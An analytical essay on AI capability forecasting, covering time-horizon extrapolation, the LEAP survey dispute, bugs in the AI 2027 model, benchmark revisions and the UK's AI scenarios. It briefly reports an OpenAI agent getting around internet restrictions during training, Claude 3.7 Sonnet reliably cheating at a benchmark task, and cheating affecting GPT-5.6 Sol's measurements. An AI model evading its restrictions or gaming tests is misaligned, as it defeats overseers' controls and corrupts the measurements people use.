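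The result for Progress Accelerates depends almost entirely on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes a fraction r of the time of the previous one, n doublings take D × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r) months. With r = 0.9, the total never exceeds 10D, so if D is seven months, the formula gives an infinite time horizon within 70 months. Nobody has measured this rate, and the OECD calls the 10% figure "relatively arbitrary". The OECD shows that the scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling came 30% faster, and in 2034 if each came 3% faster.

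A planner who starts from more recent figures will have similar trouble with the simplest version of the formula. METR's estimate of 12 hours in February 2026 comes 58 months before the end of 2030. The Government Office for Science cites a doubling time of seven months, which gives 8.3 doublings over that period and a time horizon of about 3,700 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work. The more recent estimate of four months gives 14.5 doublings and a horizon of about 278,000 hours, or roughly 140 years of full-time work for one person.

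Neither figure should be taken literally. Changing D from seven months to four multiplies the answer by 74, and researchers still disagree about which is right. The 12-hour starting value is uncertain too. METR's interval for it runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so at a seven-month doubling time the result for 2030 ranges from about 1,700 to 21,000 hours. The formula also assumes that D stays the same for almost five years. The OECD expects electricity supply to start limiting the growth of training runs around 2030, which could lengthen D, while AI systems that help with AI research could shorten it.

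It's also unclear what a horizon of 278,000 hours would mean. METR's method measures AI against the time a skilled person needs for a task, and no person has ever completed a task of that size alone. Work on this scale takes a large team, and much of the difficulty is in dividing it up and coordinating people. Similarly, the OECD stops its extrapolations at one month because it assumes that the time horizon is no longer a useful indicator beyond that. Its month is 43,830 minutes, including nights and weekends, which equals over four months of full-time work.

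The formula is more useful when rearranged to estimate when AI will reach a level that matters to the planner: t = D × log₂(H/H₀). A month of full-time work is 3.8 doublings away from 12 hours. AI would get there around May 2028 with a seven-month doubling time and around June 2027 with a four-month one. These dates are only a year apart, so they're much easier to plan with than two horizons that differ by a factor of 74. In its middle trajectory, the UK Government Office for Science describes tasks of "a month or longer" as what continued progress would bring by 2030, but on its own figures AI would pass a month about two years earlier. The Office stresses that it drew on several kinds of evidence and didn't just extrapolate one benchmark.

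### The dispute over LEAP's "slow" scenario

LEAP describes its three scenarios in words, without scores. The Forecasting Research Institute counts AI as capable of a task only if it can do the task for no more than a 2025 professional would earn in the same time, and about as reliably as professionals do. The task counts even if nobody is allowed to use AI for it or wants to.

In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 can write literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student, resolve most customer complaints, and produce a three-minute song that listeners judge equal to a major-label release. It can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, though more slowly than most people and with occasional help.

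In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in November 2025, a critic objected that even this slowest option describes something close to human-level general AI. Panellists could not answer "none of these", so anyone who expected AI to stagnate still had to work with the slow scenario. The critic's main worry was anchoring, since panellists may come to see a good deal of progress as the minimum if the lowest option already includes household robots. The critic wanted a lowest scenario in which AI more or less stands still until 2031, which is close to the OECD's Progress Stalls scenario.

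A co-author of the LEAP report replied in the comments, noting that forum posts by people at the institute aren't its official positions. Respondents were asked which scenario matches best, the co-author pointed out, so "slow" also covers worlds slower than the one described. The co-author said that more scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse, and that other LEAP questions cover a wider range. The co-author added that some people had made the opposite complaint, that the slow scenario had already happened.

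That last complaint looks stronger for software than for robots. Completing half of all eight-hour jobs amounts to a 50% time horizon of eight hours, and METR's estimate for the best model passed that about three months after the exchange. But freelance jobs are messier than METR's tasks, and the scenario also requires the robots. The slow scenario is therefore less extreme than the critic suggested, at least for software. The institute still hasn't ruled out anchoring. To do so, it would need to give some panellists a version with a lower option and compare the answers. The author said LEAP includes tests of framing and the results would follow. Until then, readers should treat the share for "slow" as a share for "slow or slower".

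The critic's other objection led to the correction mentioned earlier, in which the institute stopped presenting predicted vote shares as probabilities. Asking about the panel's future vote lets the institute reward accurate predictions on a question that no outside event can settle. The critic gave the example of asking experts what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain Icelandic volcano has erupted. The true answer will be close to 0% or 100%, so someone who puts the chance of an eruption at 51% should answer 100%. The LEAP author at first defended using probabilities, provided that the text mentioned best matching. Another forum user also pressed the point, and by early December, according to the critic, the institute had changed the wording in its report and its forum announcement.

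The expected share of the panel choosing "rapid" can differ from the probability of a rapid world. Let p be the probability that the world in 2030 is closest to the rapid scenario. Let a be the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" in that case, and b the share that would choose it in a slower world. The expected share is then p × a + (1 − p) × b. LEAP's average answer was 23%. If the panel will largely agree about what happened, with a at 90% and b at 5%, that answer implies a probability of 21%. If a is only 60% and b is still 5%, it implies 33%. The institute didn't ask about a or b, so readers can't convert the answer into a probability. The calculation also assumes that panellists report the expected share. Someone who reports the most likely share, as in the volcano example, may give a very different number.

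### Conditional trajectories and the pauses of 2026

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project made explicit that its trajectory assumes AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. The dates are therefore estimates of how soon AI could reach each milestone if no company or government chose to slow down, not predictions of when it will. Anyone who reuses them has to decide what counts as a technical limit. A shortage of chips probably does, but it is less clear whether a shortage of investors does.

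Other issuers handle slowdowns differently. The Government Office for Science assumes that neither regulation nor public backlash has stopped AI's advance. When progress slows in its scenarios, the cause is something like scarce computing power or a conflict that disrupts supply chains, never a decision by developers to stop. The OECD's single Progress Stalls scenario could result from technical limits, a collapse in investment, public caution or deliberate policy. If the whole industry stopped for two years, a user of the OECD's set would move to a slower scenario, while a user of the AI Futures Project's trajectory would have to conclude that its condition no longer held.

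For a long time this distinction made little practical difference, because the leading developers were going as fast as they could. That changed in late summer 2026, when they began to hold back their own systems over safety concerns. At the end of August, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI described in *Path to Astra* a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and said it had kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August.

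OpenAI went further in September, after an agent got around its internet restrictions during a training run. The company said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, the Press Trust of India reported (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). Later that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

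The August pauses were probably too short to show up in any capability measure. Two weeks is about an eighth of a four-month doubling time. Even if progress had stopped everywhere for those two weeks, the time horizon would have been only about 8% shorter, far less than METR's margin of error. Other companies kept working, and a pause at one developer slows the frontier only if its rivals are well behind or also stop. The September pause had no announced end date, so it could have had a larger effect.

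OpenAI had already built GPT-6.1 Astra, so cancelling its release changed what the public could use but not what AI could do. The cancellation would delay a trajectory based on public models but not one based on the best existing system. An issuer who wants others to reuse a trajectory should therefore state which of the two it describes.

To turn a conditional trajectory into a forecast, a planner has to account for the chance of a slowdown. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance that AI reaches some milestone by 2029 if nobody slows down. The planner thinks there is a 20% chance of a serious pause, which would lower the milestone's chance to 10%. The overall probability is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. LEAP's panellists should already have made this adjustment, since the institute asks them about the world as it will be in 2030. The AI Futures Project's dates need the same adjustment before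 they can be compared with the panellists' answers.

If a milestone arrives two years late, a defender of the trajectory could use the condition as an excuse, pointing to the pauses of 2026 and calling the test void. A fairer approach is to record who paused, what they stopped and for how long, and to move the expected date back by no more than the length of the pause. OpenAI's two-week pause in August would then excuse a delay of at most two weeks.

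## Open data, open code and revised measurements

Anyone who wants to adjust a scenario's dates, whether for a pause or for a new estimate of the doubling time, needs the underlying numbers and permission to use them. Issuers can give four levels of access. The first is a document that is only free to read. The second adds a licence to copy and adapt the text and tables. The third adds machine-readable data, such as a spreadsheet, so users don't have to retype the numbers. The fourth adds code that reproduces the result, so outsiders can rerun the calculation and change one assumption at a time. Issuers sometimes skip a level. For example, if they put code online without a licence, anyone can inspect it, but copyright law generally prohibits others from publishing a modified version.

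The two public bodies publish under open licences. The Government Office for Science uses the Open Government Licence, and the OECD paper has a Creative Commons licence (CC BY 4.0). Both let anyone adapt the material, even commercially, if they credit the source. The OECD's licence excludes third-party material, such as the time horizons the paper takes from METR and the benchmark data it takes from Epoch AI. An economist can republish the OECD's scenario scores but should check METR's and Epoch AI's terms before reproducing their charts.

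Neither set of scenarios depends on complicated code. The British set contains only 30 scores (five scenarios on six axes), which anyone can copy by hand in a few minutes. A single data file would still prevent the narrative and the annex from giving different distribution scores for Slow Burn. The OECD prints the starting values, doubling times and rules for its extrapolations, so anyone can reproduce them in a spreadsheet. Its scores on the nine indicators are expert judgements, which code cannot reproduce.

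CFG's storylines and LEAP's reports are free to read, and the wording of LEAP's questions is public. Anyone who wants to adapt either set should look for licence terms first. The AI Futures Project went further and published the simulation behind AI 2027's dates. Outsiders have since scrutinised that simulation more than any other part of these scenario sets.

### What readers found in the AI 2027 model

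In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimate when the leading AI company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task that the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. Specifically, 5% of the company's computing power must be enough to run 30 copies of the system for each of its research engineers, and each copy must finish tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

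The simpler of their two methods extrapolates METR's time horizon from 15 minutes at 80% success in early 2025, with a median doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland gives a 45% chance that the doubling time stays constant, a 45% chance that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last (superexponential growth), and a 10% chance that each takes 10% more. The simulation speeds up progress as AI starts to help with research, and stops when the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. It then adds a few months for AI to become fast and cheap enough, and subtracts a little because companies have better systems than the public does. Thousands of runs with randomly drawn inputs give a distribution of dates, and Lifland's median was August 2027.

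The second method starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate when AI will match the best humans on it, then add time for each gap between the benchmark and real work, such as larger codebases and vaguer instructions. Lifland's median with this method was December 2028.

In June 2025 a pseudonymous blogger, titotal, published a long critique of the model and its code. The AI 2027 team had offered rewards for such criticism and paid titotal $500. The team first replied in a comment, then published a full answer in December, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*.

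The clearest error was in the simulation's progress multiplier, which measures how much AI speeds up research. A multiplier of 1.1 means that research goes 10% faster than it would without AI. Lifland wanted the multiplier to rise from about 1.1 in 2025 to 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. He meant to interpolate only the part above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87 at the halfway point, but the code interpolated the whole multiplier, which gives √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06. Simulated research at that point was therefore over 60% faster than he intended.

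titotal exposed this by running the model backwards. In earlier years the multiplier fell below 1, as if the AI tools of the time had slowed research down. The team fixed the bug and compared the new curve with six people's estimates of how much past models had helped. It fitted reasonably well. The fix alone moved the median back by nine months, and the team admits it would have caught the bug before publication if it had tried the same test.

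Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, after suggestions from another reader, Peter Johnson. That revision moved the median of the simpler method from August 2027 to February 2029. A better treatment of diminishing returns to research was the biggest change and accounted for 13 months of the shift. Together, the revision and the bug fix moved the median to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The team calls corrections like this normal in a young field. The new median is well within the original 80% interval of 2025 to 2039, but a 27-month shift is large for a model that people used to judge whether 2027 was plausible.

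titotal also found that the starting time horizon has no effect on when the superexponential curve reaches infinity. As in the OECD's fastest scenario, which uses the same 10% rule, all the doublings together take ten times as long as the first. With a first doubling of 4.5 months from March 2025, that leads to December 2028 even if AI starts at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes.

The team replies that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the ease of each doubling depends on how capable AI already is. For example, if a doubling takes five months at a horizon of 15 minutes, the first doubling from one millisecond, about 20 doublings earlier, should take about 40 months. The whole curve then shifts by some 29 years. This reply is reasonable, but the program left the adjustment to the user, so someone who changed only the starting horizon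 would get a misleading date.

A widely shared graph showed a single curve next to METR's measurements, but the curve came from a simplified calculation, not from the published model. The team meant each doubling of the horizon to be 15% easier than the last, but later discovered that the code had applied the 15% to each doubling of the horizon's logarithm. By then, two members of the team had publicly compared new METR results with the curve. The team argues in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* that these comparisons understated its case, because the curve was higher in 2025 than the model's central path. Even if that's right, the graph misled anyone who took it as a test of the model.

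The RE-Bench step had less influence on the forecast than it seemed. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to the best scores, which put saturation (a score of 1.5) in 2026. But the simulation used each forecaster's own range of dates, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The write-up included these ranges, so a careful reader could have noticed this. The team defends using judgement here but largely accepts that the step had little point, and it left RE-Bench out of its next model.

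The main disagreement is over superexponential growth. titotal thinks the model gives it too much weight, and points out that many different curves fit the existing data. The team agrees about the curves but now thinks the 45% weight was too low. One of its arguments is that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, and a horizon that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite. Another is that long tasks mostly require planning and noticing mistakes, which carry over between tasks better than specialised knowledge does. Going from a 1,000-year horizon to a 2,000-year one should therefore take less progress than going from one minute to two.

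The argument from infinite horizons needs a further assumption, because even a superhuman AI could fail at more than 20% of very long tasks. The team considers a human coder sped up 100 times, who could make 100 attempts in the time allowed for one. With a 2% chance of success per attempt, at least one attempt would succeed 87% of the time. But the coder would also have to recognise which attempt succeeded, and that could be very hard for a ten-year project with a vague goal.

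Neither argument establishes when growth should start to speed up. Lifland guesses that it should at horizons of weeks to months. He also estimated the difficulty of successive doublings without checking what his answers implied for the formula, and by those estimates, the formula seemed too aggressive at short horizons. He kept it because he found no better function of similar simplicity. The case for eventual acceleration seems decent, but it gives much less support to a curve that accelerates from a horizon of 15 minutes onwards.

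Open code made it possible to find the interpolation bug, but it didn't ensure that anyone would. In *The practical value of flawed models*, another blogger describes running the simulation with the chance of superexponential growth set close to zero, because the assumption looked suspicious. The blogger still missed many of the problems that titotal found.

Other mistakes can't be found in the code. Lifland had estimated that AI coders would need 6.9 months to become fast and cheap enough, and the program took that number as an input. In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic added a note to the write-up saying that his reasoning had confused cost with the number of copies. The correct calculation would have given 0.7 or 1.9 years, depending on the data. Readers could check this estimate only because his reasoning was also public.

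### The Scenario Compass

Climate modellers already share scenarios through common databases such as the Scenario Compass, which collects scenarios from many teams for researchers and for use in the IPCC's next assessment report. *Call for scenario submissions to the Scenario Compass Initiative*, from IAMC, a consortium of modelling groups, requires each scenario to come from a formal quantitative model and extend to at least 2040, preferably to 2100. Teams upload global scenarios through one portal and national or regional ones through another.

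The database's curators then vet each scenario for consistency with recent global trends. A scenario with badly wrong figures for recent energy use, for example, is a poor starting point for projections to 2050. According to the Scenario Compass Initiative, separate working groups develop the criteria for energy and for land use, and another assesses each scenario's climate implications. The database presents the scenarios in a consistent format and lists each one's source, usually a peer-reviewed study. It combines the collection from the IPCC's last report with newer sets.

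Teams that contribute to the Scenario Compass keep full rights to their data. They can share unpublished scenarios with the IPCC's authors and ask to keep them private until a journal accepts the accompanying paper. Once the data are public, researchers can use them in scientific analysis if they cite both the original team and the database, but the licence restricts redistribution. The Scenario Compass offers much better data than the OECD's AI paper, but under a stricter licence.

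Most AI scenario sets wouldn't qualify for a database with these rules, since they consist of narratives and end in 2030. The vetting would be easier to copy. In the OECD's Progress Stalls scenario, AI in mid-2030 completes four-hour software tasks half the time, yet METR's estimate for the best model had already reached about 12 hours in February 2026. A curator would have to return that figure for revision, although the scenario could still describe a long plateau from a newer baseline. The arrangement for unpublished data would also suit AI developers who are willing to share measurements of unreleased systems with scenario writers but not yet with the public.

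The Bezos Earth Fund funds the Scenario Compass, and a member of the fund's staff co-chairs the steering committee, so the project isn't independent of its funder. People from universities and research institutes lead the working groups, which gives some protection in the choice of vetting criteria, where it matters most.

### When the measurements change

Vetting scenarios against recent trends requires a reliable record of those trends, and the record for AI keeps changing. The OECD started its software extrapolation from GPT-5's time horizon of 137 minutes. In January 2026, METR re-measured a range of models with a new version of its task suite and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 56%, to 214 minutes.

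Starting from 214 minutes, the eight doublings in the OECD's Progress Continues scenario lead to 38 days by mid-2030 instead of 24. That exceeds the OECD's one-month limit, so the scenario would end with the same entry as Progress Accelerates, "over a month".

In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical modelling, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. If the full cut applied to GPT-5, the OECD's extrapolation would end at almost exactly one month. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or roughly six weeks of progress at a four-month doubling time. The correction is small compared with METR's margins of error, but it affects the newest models most, so it lowers the growth rate as well as the baseline.

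Some values are hard to use. METR's suite contained few tasks of 16 hours or more, so it couldn't reliably measure horizons beyond that. METR added longer tasks in November 2026, which should help but also changes the measuring instrument again. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR got three incompatible values depending on how it treated cheating. An issuer who uses one of them as a baseline needs to say which treatment produced it.

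Benchmarks change too. Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems, in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of them. Scores from before and after the correction come from different versions of the test, though both have the same name. Users sometimes create their own versions. Lifland and Jurkovic dropped two of RE-Bench's seven tasks, one because a model could succeed by luck and one because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated at it. But when they chose the score that counts as saturation, they started from the average estimated maximum for all seven.

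In February 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support for another benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Models had also seen some of the problems in training. AI 2027's median doubling time of 4.5 months was based partly on SWE-bench Verified. Lifland and Jurkovic weighed the benchmark's doubling time of 2.5 months against METR's figures of 3.5 months for recent progress and seven months for the longer run. They combined these by judgement, without fixed weights, so nobody can recalculate the median with the benchmark removed.

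Revisions to the ECI are smaller. New benchmark results can slightly alter the scores of old models. OpenAI's o1, for example, scores 142.3 in one edition of the table and 142.7 in a later one. The difference equals about ten days of progress at 15 points a year.

### Keeping an old trajectory usable

The simplest precaution is to cite a fixed version of every measure. A complete reference to GPT-5's time horizon gives the model, the success rate, the version of the task suite, the date the issuer took the value, and any rule about cheating. A saved copy of the data table is better still, because web pages change. With this information, a reader who finds 137 minutes in one document and 214 in another can see that METR changed its measurement and that neither writer made a mistake.

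When a measure changes, the issuer can rerun the old edition on the new data by keeping the original rules, replacing the inputs one at a time, and publishing the old and new results together. For Progress Continues, the new starting value alone raises the result for mid-2030 from 24 to 38 days. METR's January data give a doubling time of about 196 days for the whole period since 2019, slightly less than the OECD's seven months. Using both new values raises the result to about 62 days. Replacing inputs separately shows how much each revision matters and separates new data from new opinions about the future. The method works only where the issuer has stated a rule, so the OECD can use it for its extrapolations but not for its scores for creativity or social skills.

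A planner sometimes needs one continuous series even though the old and new measurements cover different years. The usual solution is to splice them over a period that they share:

1. Find the models that have a value in both series.
2. Divide the new value by the old one for each model. For GPT-5, the ratio is 214 / 137 = 1.56.
3. Check whether the ratios are similar for weak and strong models.
4. If they are, take their geometric mean and multiply all the older values by it.

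If the ratio rises with capability, a single factor will hide a change in the growth rate, so the planner needs a factor that varies with the horizon. The ECI's zero point is arbitrary, which makes the ratio of two scores meaningless. The planner instead has to fit a straight line, new score = a + b × old score, to at least two models that have both scores, and preferably many more.

Splicing can't fix a difference in what the series measure. METR's record already combines three sets of tasks, and the AI 2027 team gives less weight to the earliest models because their tasks seem different in kind. It doubts that GPT-3 had an 80% time horizon of two seconds. The team's own definitions also varied. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* explains that the benchmark-based method measured tasks by the time top experts would need, while METR timed less specialised people. The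 team guesses that this makes about a fivefold difference, far more than either of METR's revisions in 2026.

### Why the AI Futures Project added coding uplift and revenue

An issuer can also rely on several measures, so that revising one doesn't change the whole scenario. The AI Futures Project did this in August 2026. Until then, its newer model had used only the time horizon to estimate the date of the Automated Coder (AC), the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project now also uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers, and the annual revenue of the leading AI developer.

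Nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to reach AC, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. For the similar superhuman coder, Lifland's 80% interval in 2025 ran from one month to 1,200 years. That is a range of nearly 14 doublings, so at a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, this uncertainty alone spreads the arrival date over more than five years. The long dispute over superexponential growth makes the date even less certain. Coding uplift has a clearer threshold, because the model can be used to calculate how large the speed-up should be when a company no longer needs its human coders. The project also expects uplift to grow closer to exponentially than time horizon does, so the shape of the curve matters less.

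The team uses all three measures to estimate how much effective compute AC requires. Effective compute is the computing power used to train a system, adjusted for better software. A new algorithm that gets the same capability from half the computing power doubles effective compute. For the time horizon and revenue, the team extrapolates the measure and guesses what value corresponds to AC. For uplift, the team enters today's speed-up and its growth rate, and the model calculates the effective compute at which AC arrives.

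The model then converts effective compute into the ECI, so that users see a published score instead of an abstract quantity. If E is effective compute, E₀ its present value and g the number of powers of ten by which it currently grows each year, the conversion is:

ECI = 161 + (15 / g) × log₁₀(E / E₀)

The constants match the ECI in August 2026, when the best score was 161 and rising by 15 points a year. Each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points. If effective compute grows faster than it does now, for instance because AI speeds up research, the ECI rises by more than 15 points a year.

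The conversion depends on Epoch AI's scale and on the date when the team set the constants. GPT-6 Astra appeared a month later with a score of 166, which is five points above the constant of 161, or four months of progress at the August rate. Major models come out at irregular intervals, so a jump like that doesn't necessarily mean the trend has sped up. Anyone who updates the 161 should check growth over a longer period before also changing the rate of 15 points a year.

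Revenue in turn depends on the ECI, and has so far grown about tenfold for every 15-point increase. The relationship is loose because revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, but the team expects growth to slow, and its median estimates for current growth are fivefold to sevenfold a year.

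The three measures give similar dates for AC, which the team takes as somewhat encouraging. But the estimates aren't independent, because they all use the same model and the same people chose the parameters. One team member notes that the model's main input data haven't been updated since December 2025. The team tried to choose the parameters without looking at the results first, but Lifland saw the output of a simplified uplift model before he set his uplift values.

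Uplift gets the most weight in the model, but it is harder to measure than the time horizon. The AI Futures Project relies partly on surveys of Anthropic staff. In one, 30 of the heaviest users of the company's coding tool reported a median uplift of 1.25. In another, seven months later, the geometric mean was 4. A METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Kokotajlo settled on a present value of 2. Repeating one survey with the same question and the same kind of engineers would probably improve this part of the forecast more than refining the model again.

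## Tools for using and adapting scenarios

A reader who thinks Kokotajlo's twofold uplift is too high can enter a lower figure on the AI Futures Model's website and see how the dates change. Most scenario sets have no such tool, so a reader who disagrees with one assumption has to rewrite part of the story.

Users who can adjust a scenario's assumptions also need to know where each default value comes from, because a measurement and a guess look the same on a slider. They need results that a spreadsheet or another model can read, together with the settings that produced them. They also need guidance, preferably from the scenario's publisher, on what the scenario can't support.

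### How the AI Futures Model works

The model follows the leading AI company through three stages:

1. AI takes over coding. The simulation adds the work of human engineers and AI agents together into one quantity of coding labour. More coding labour lets the company set up experiments faster, which speeds up AI progress. The stage ends with the Automated Coder.
2. AI takes over research decisions. Faster coding helps less once the company runs short of computing power for experiments. Further gains then depend on research taste, the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, whose taste matches that of the best human researcher.
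3. AI research continues without people. New ideas get harder to find, but AI's taste keeps improving. If taste improves fast enough, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, and superintelligence can follow within months. Otherwise, further progress depends on more computing power.

Like the AI 2027 simulation, the model runs many times with random inputs to produce a range of dates. Some inputs are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. One guess is how many times more the best human researchers get out of their experiments than median researchers do, because of their better research taste. The AI Futures Project's three forecasters all estimate about four. The model extends this scale exponentially, so an AI whose taste is three times as far above the median as the best human's would get 4³ = 64 times as much out of its experiments as a median researcher. Nobody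 knows whether research taste follows this pattern beyond the human range.

The home page shows the five most influential parameters. Users can change many others, switch off features with checkboxes, and choose whether coding uplift, revenue or the time horizon determines the date of the Automated Coder. A separate page shows how sensitive the results are to each input. Since August 2026 the model has also simulated the training of the company's leading system, so users can estimate the effect of a policy that limits computing power.

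These controls can accommodate some quite basic disagreements. In a discussion on the AI Futures Project's blog, a physicist objected to the assumption that time horizons will grow superexponentially. The physicist argued that a software engineer who works for 40 years and spends a quarter of that time on engineering has a maximum horizon of ten years, so an AI that is 80% reliable at ten-year tasks is already superhuman. Kokotajlo disagreed about the trend but called the position reasonable. Anyone who holds the physicist's view can make the growth exponential by setting one parameter to 1, and can lower the horizon required for the Automated Coder.

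Another reader found that the documentation gave Lifland's required horizon as 125 years and the website gave it as 130. The difference came from rounding and hardly matters for such an uncertain number, but people who want to reproduce a result need the exact value. They should also save the settings and the date with every result, because the defaults change.

The forecasters adjust the model's output. The model treats progress in training data as proportional to progress in algorithms, and Lifland moves his dates later partly because data could be a bottleneck. The model's output for Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, is a 70% chance of the Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He finds this overconfident and lowers the figures to 60% and 80%. An economist who copies the raw output will therefore be more confident than Halstead is.

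### A calculation with three inputs

The project also offers a simpler calculation that anyone can do by hand. Let u be today's coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so AI's contribution is u − 1. If that contribution doubles every D months, it reaches (u − 1) × 2^(t/D) after t months. The Automated Coder arrives when the contribution equals U − 1, where U is the uplift a company would have at that point. Solving for t gives:

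months to Automated Coder = D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are u = 2, D = 5 months and U = 20. With these values, AI's contribution has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. The table counts from August 2026 and shows the effect of changing one input.

| Present uplift (u) | Doubling time in months (D) | Required uplift (U) | Months to Automated Coder | Date |
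|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 20 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 20 | 15 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 | 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 | 20 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 13 | September 2027 |

The evidence is weakest for the required uplift because nobody has observed an Automated Coder. The full model gives 32 in the median case. Kokotajlo lowers this to 20 because the full model leaves out the fact that AI can complete a coding task less efficiently than a person would. Using 20 instead of 32 makes less than four months' difference.

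A reader of the AI Futures Project's August update raised the more basic objection that if AI can't complete any work without human coders, a company that fires them produces nothing, no matter how much faster AI had made them. Someone replied that AI will take over coding gradually, so uplift fairly indicates how close it is to working alone. The reader later added that the threshold could be wrong in either direction, because managers might hand all coding to AI well before a 32-fold uplift, or only after the best coders have far exceeded it. This seems right, and it makes the threshold much less certain than the small difference between 20 and 32 suggests.

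Present uplift matters more. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 also takes into account a private estimate of 1.7 by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which covers all AI research labour, not just coding. The low figures from METR (2026) are 1.2 for open-source developers who had also taken part in an earlier study and 1.04 for newly recruited ones. Both confidence intervals extend to tasks taking 9% longer with AI, so the data don't rule out that AI slowed the developers down. The formula gives 44 months for u = 1.04 and has no answer for u = 1.

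The highest figure, 4, comes from a staff survey that Anthropic published with its model Claude Mythos Preview. It's unclear what the respondents meant. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers a literal reading, in which having the AI helps the company as much as getting four hours of work from each technical employee for every hour they work now. Gains that large would be a reason to expect much earlier dates. But employees may have been thinking only of the tasks where AI helps most.

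Individual answers also vary widely. In Anthropic's earlier survey on Claude Opus 4.6, 16 people gave estimates ranging from 1.3 to 8. METR (2026), which ran its own survey in the spring, considers such surveys a useful complement to other evidence but flawed, mainly because people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. METR asked about speed and value separately. An engineer who uses AI to build three minor tools in an afternoon may have worked very fast without producing much of value.

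The doubling time is based on Anthropic's surveys, in which the figure rose from 1.25 to 4. AI's contribution therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings in seven months, or one every two months. Because Mythos Preview was well ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend, the team used the later date at which the trend would have reached its level, which gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who think uplift is growing more slowly.

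He argues that staff exaggeration doesn't affect the doubling time unless the exaggeration has grown. That holds if staff always overstate AI's contribution by the same factor. But Anthropic averaged the answers differently in the two surveys and probably surveyed different people, which could explain some of the increase.

It seems very likely that at least one of the survey figures is much too high. Taken at face value, an uplift of 4 in April 2026 and a doubling time of two months would have brought the Automated Coder by September. In October, OpenAI's agents still finished fewer than half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. The comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI is a different company and research involves more than coding.

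The full model is supposed to give similar results to the simple formula. With Kokotajlo's settings and uplift as the measure, a reader found that it gave a median of October 2027, seven months earlier than the formula's, and an 80% interval from November 2026 to May 2031. In the full model, the doubling time shortens as the Automated Coder approaches, and AI's help with research changes the growth of effective compute. The formula is easier to check, but it leaves out the feedback that worries many people who use these models.

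### Adapting the British scenarios

The Government Office for Science provides briefings, workshops and written guidance, and its foresight team offers to help departments use them. Annex A of the 2026 edition summarises the capability trajectories. A department can keep one of these trajectories fixed and write its own account of what follows for schools, courts or hospitals. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* reports that *AI Scenarios 2030* recommends six actions for departments, the first of which is to ask how a team would meet its objectives in each scenario.

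Suppose a department plans to retrain redundant customer service staff as accountants. In Slow Burn, the mildest scenario for jobs, customer service and accountancy are both among the occupations that AI affects most, so the plan would move people from one shrinking field to another. Health and education lose few jobs in that scenario, so the department could retrain people for those instead. In Transformation Economy, AI can do most of what a remote worker does from 2029, so retraining for almost any desk job looks risky. Augmented Growth has equally capable AI but also many new jobs, so retraining could work if the courses keep up with them. Comparing the scenarios shows that the plan depends heavily on the choice of new occupation, though it doesn't show which future to expect.

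The Office is fairly open about the limits of its scenarios. The scenarios generally assume that more capable AI leads to wider adoption, although law, culture or restricted access could keep adoption low. A department that wants to study a future where few organisations use very capable AI has to write that scenario itself. The Office also warns that shortages of energy, data and computing power could limit widespread use in many futures. The scenarios give less attention to job quality and loneliness than to job losses, so policymakers may need to develop those topics further.

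The shared baseline helps departments coordinate, but if it underestimates AI, every department will be unprepared in the same way. A department with a lot at stake should probably also test its plans against one scenario from outside the set.

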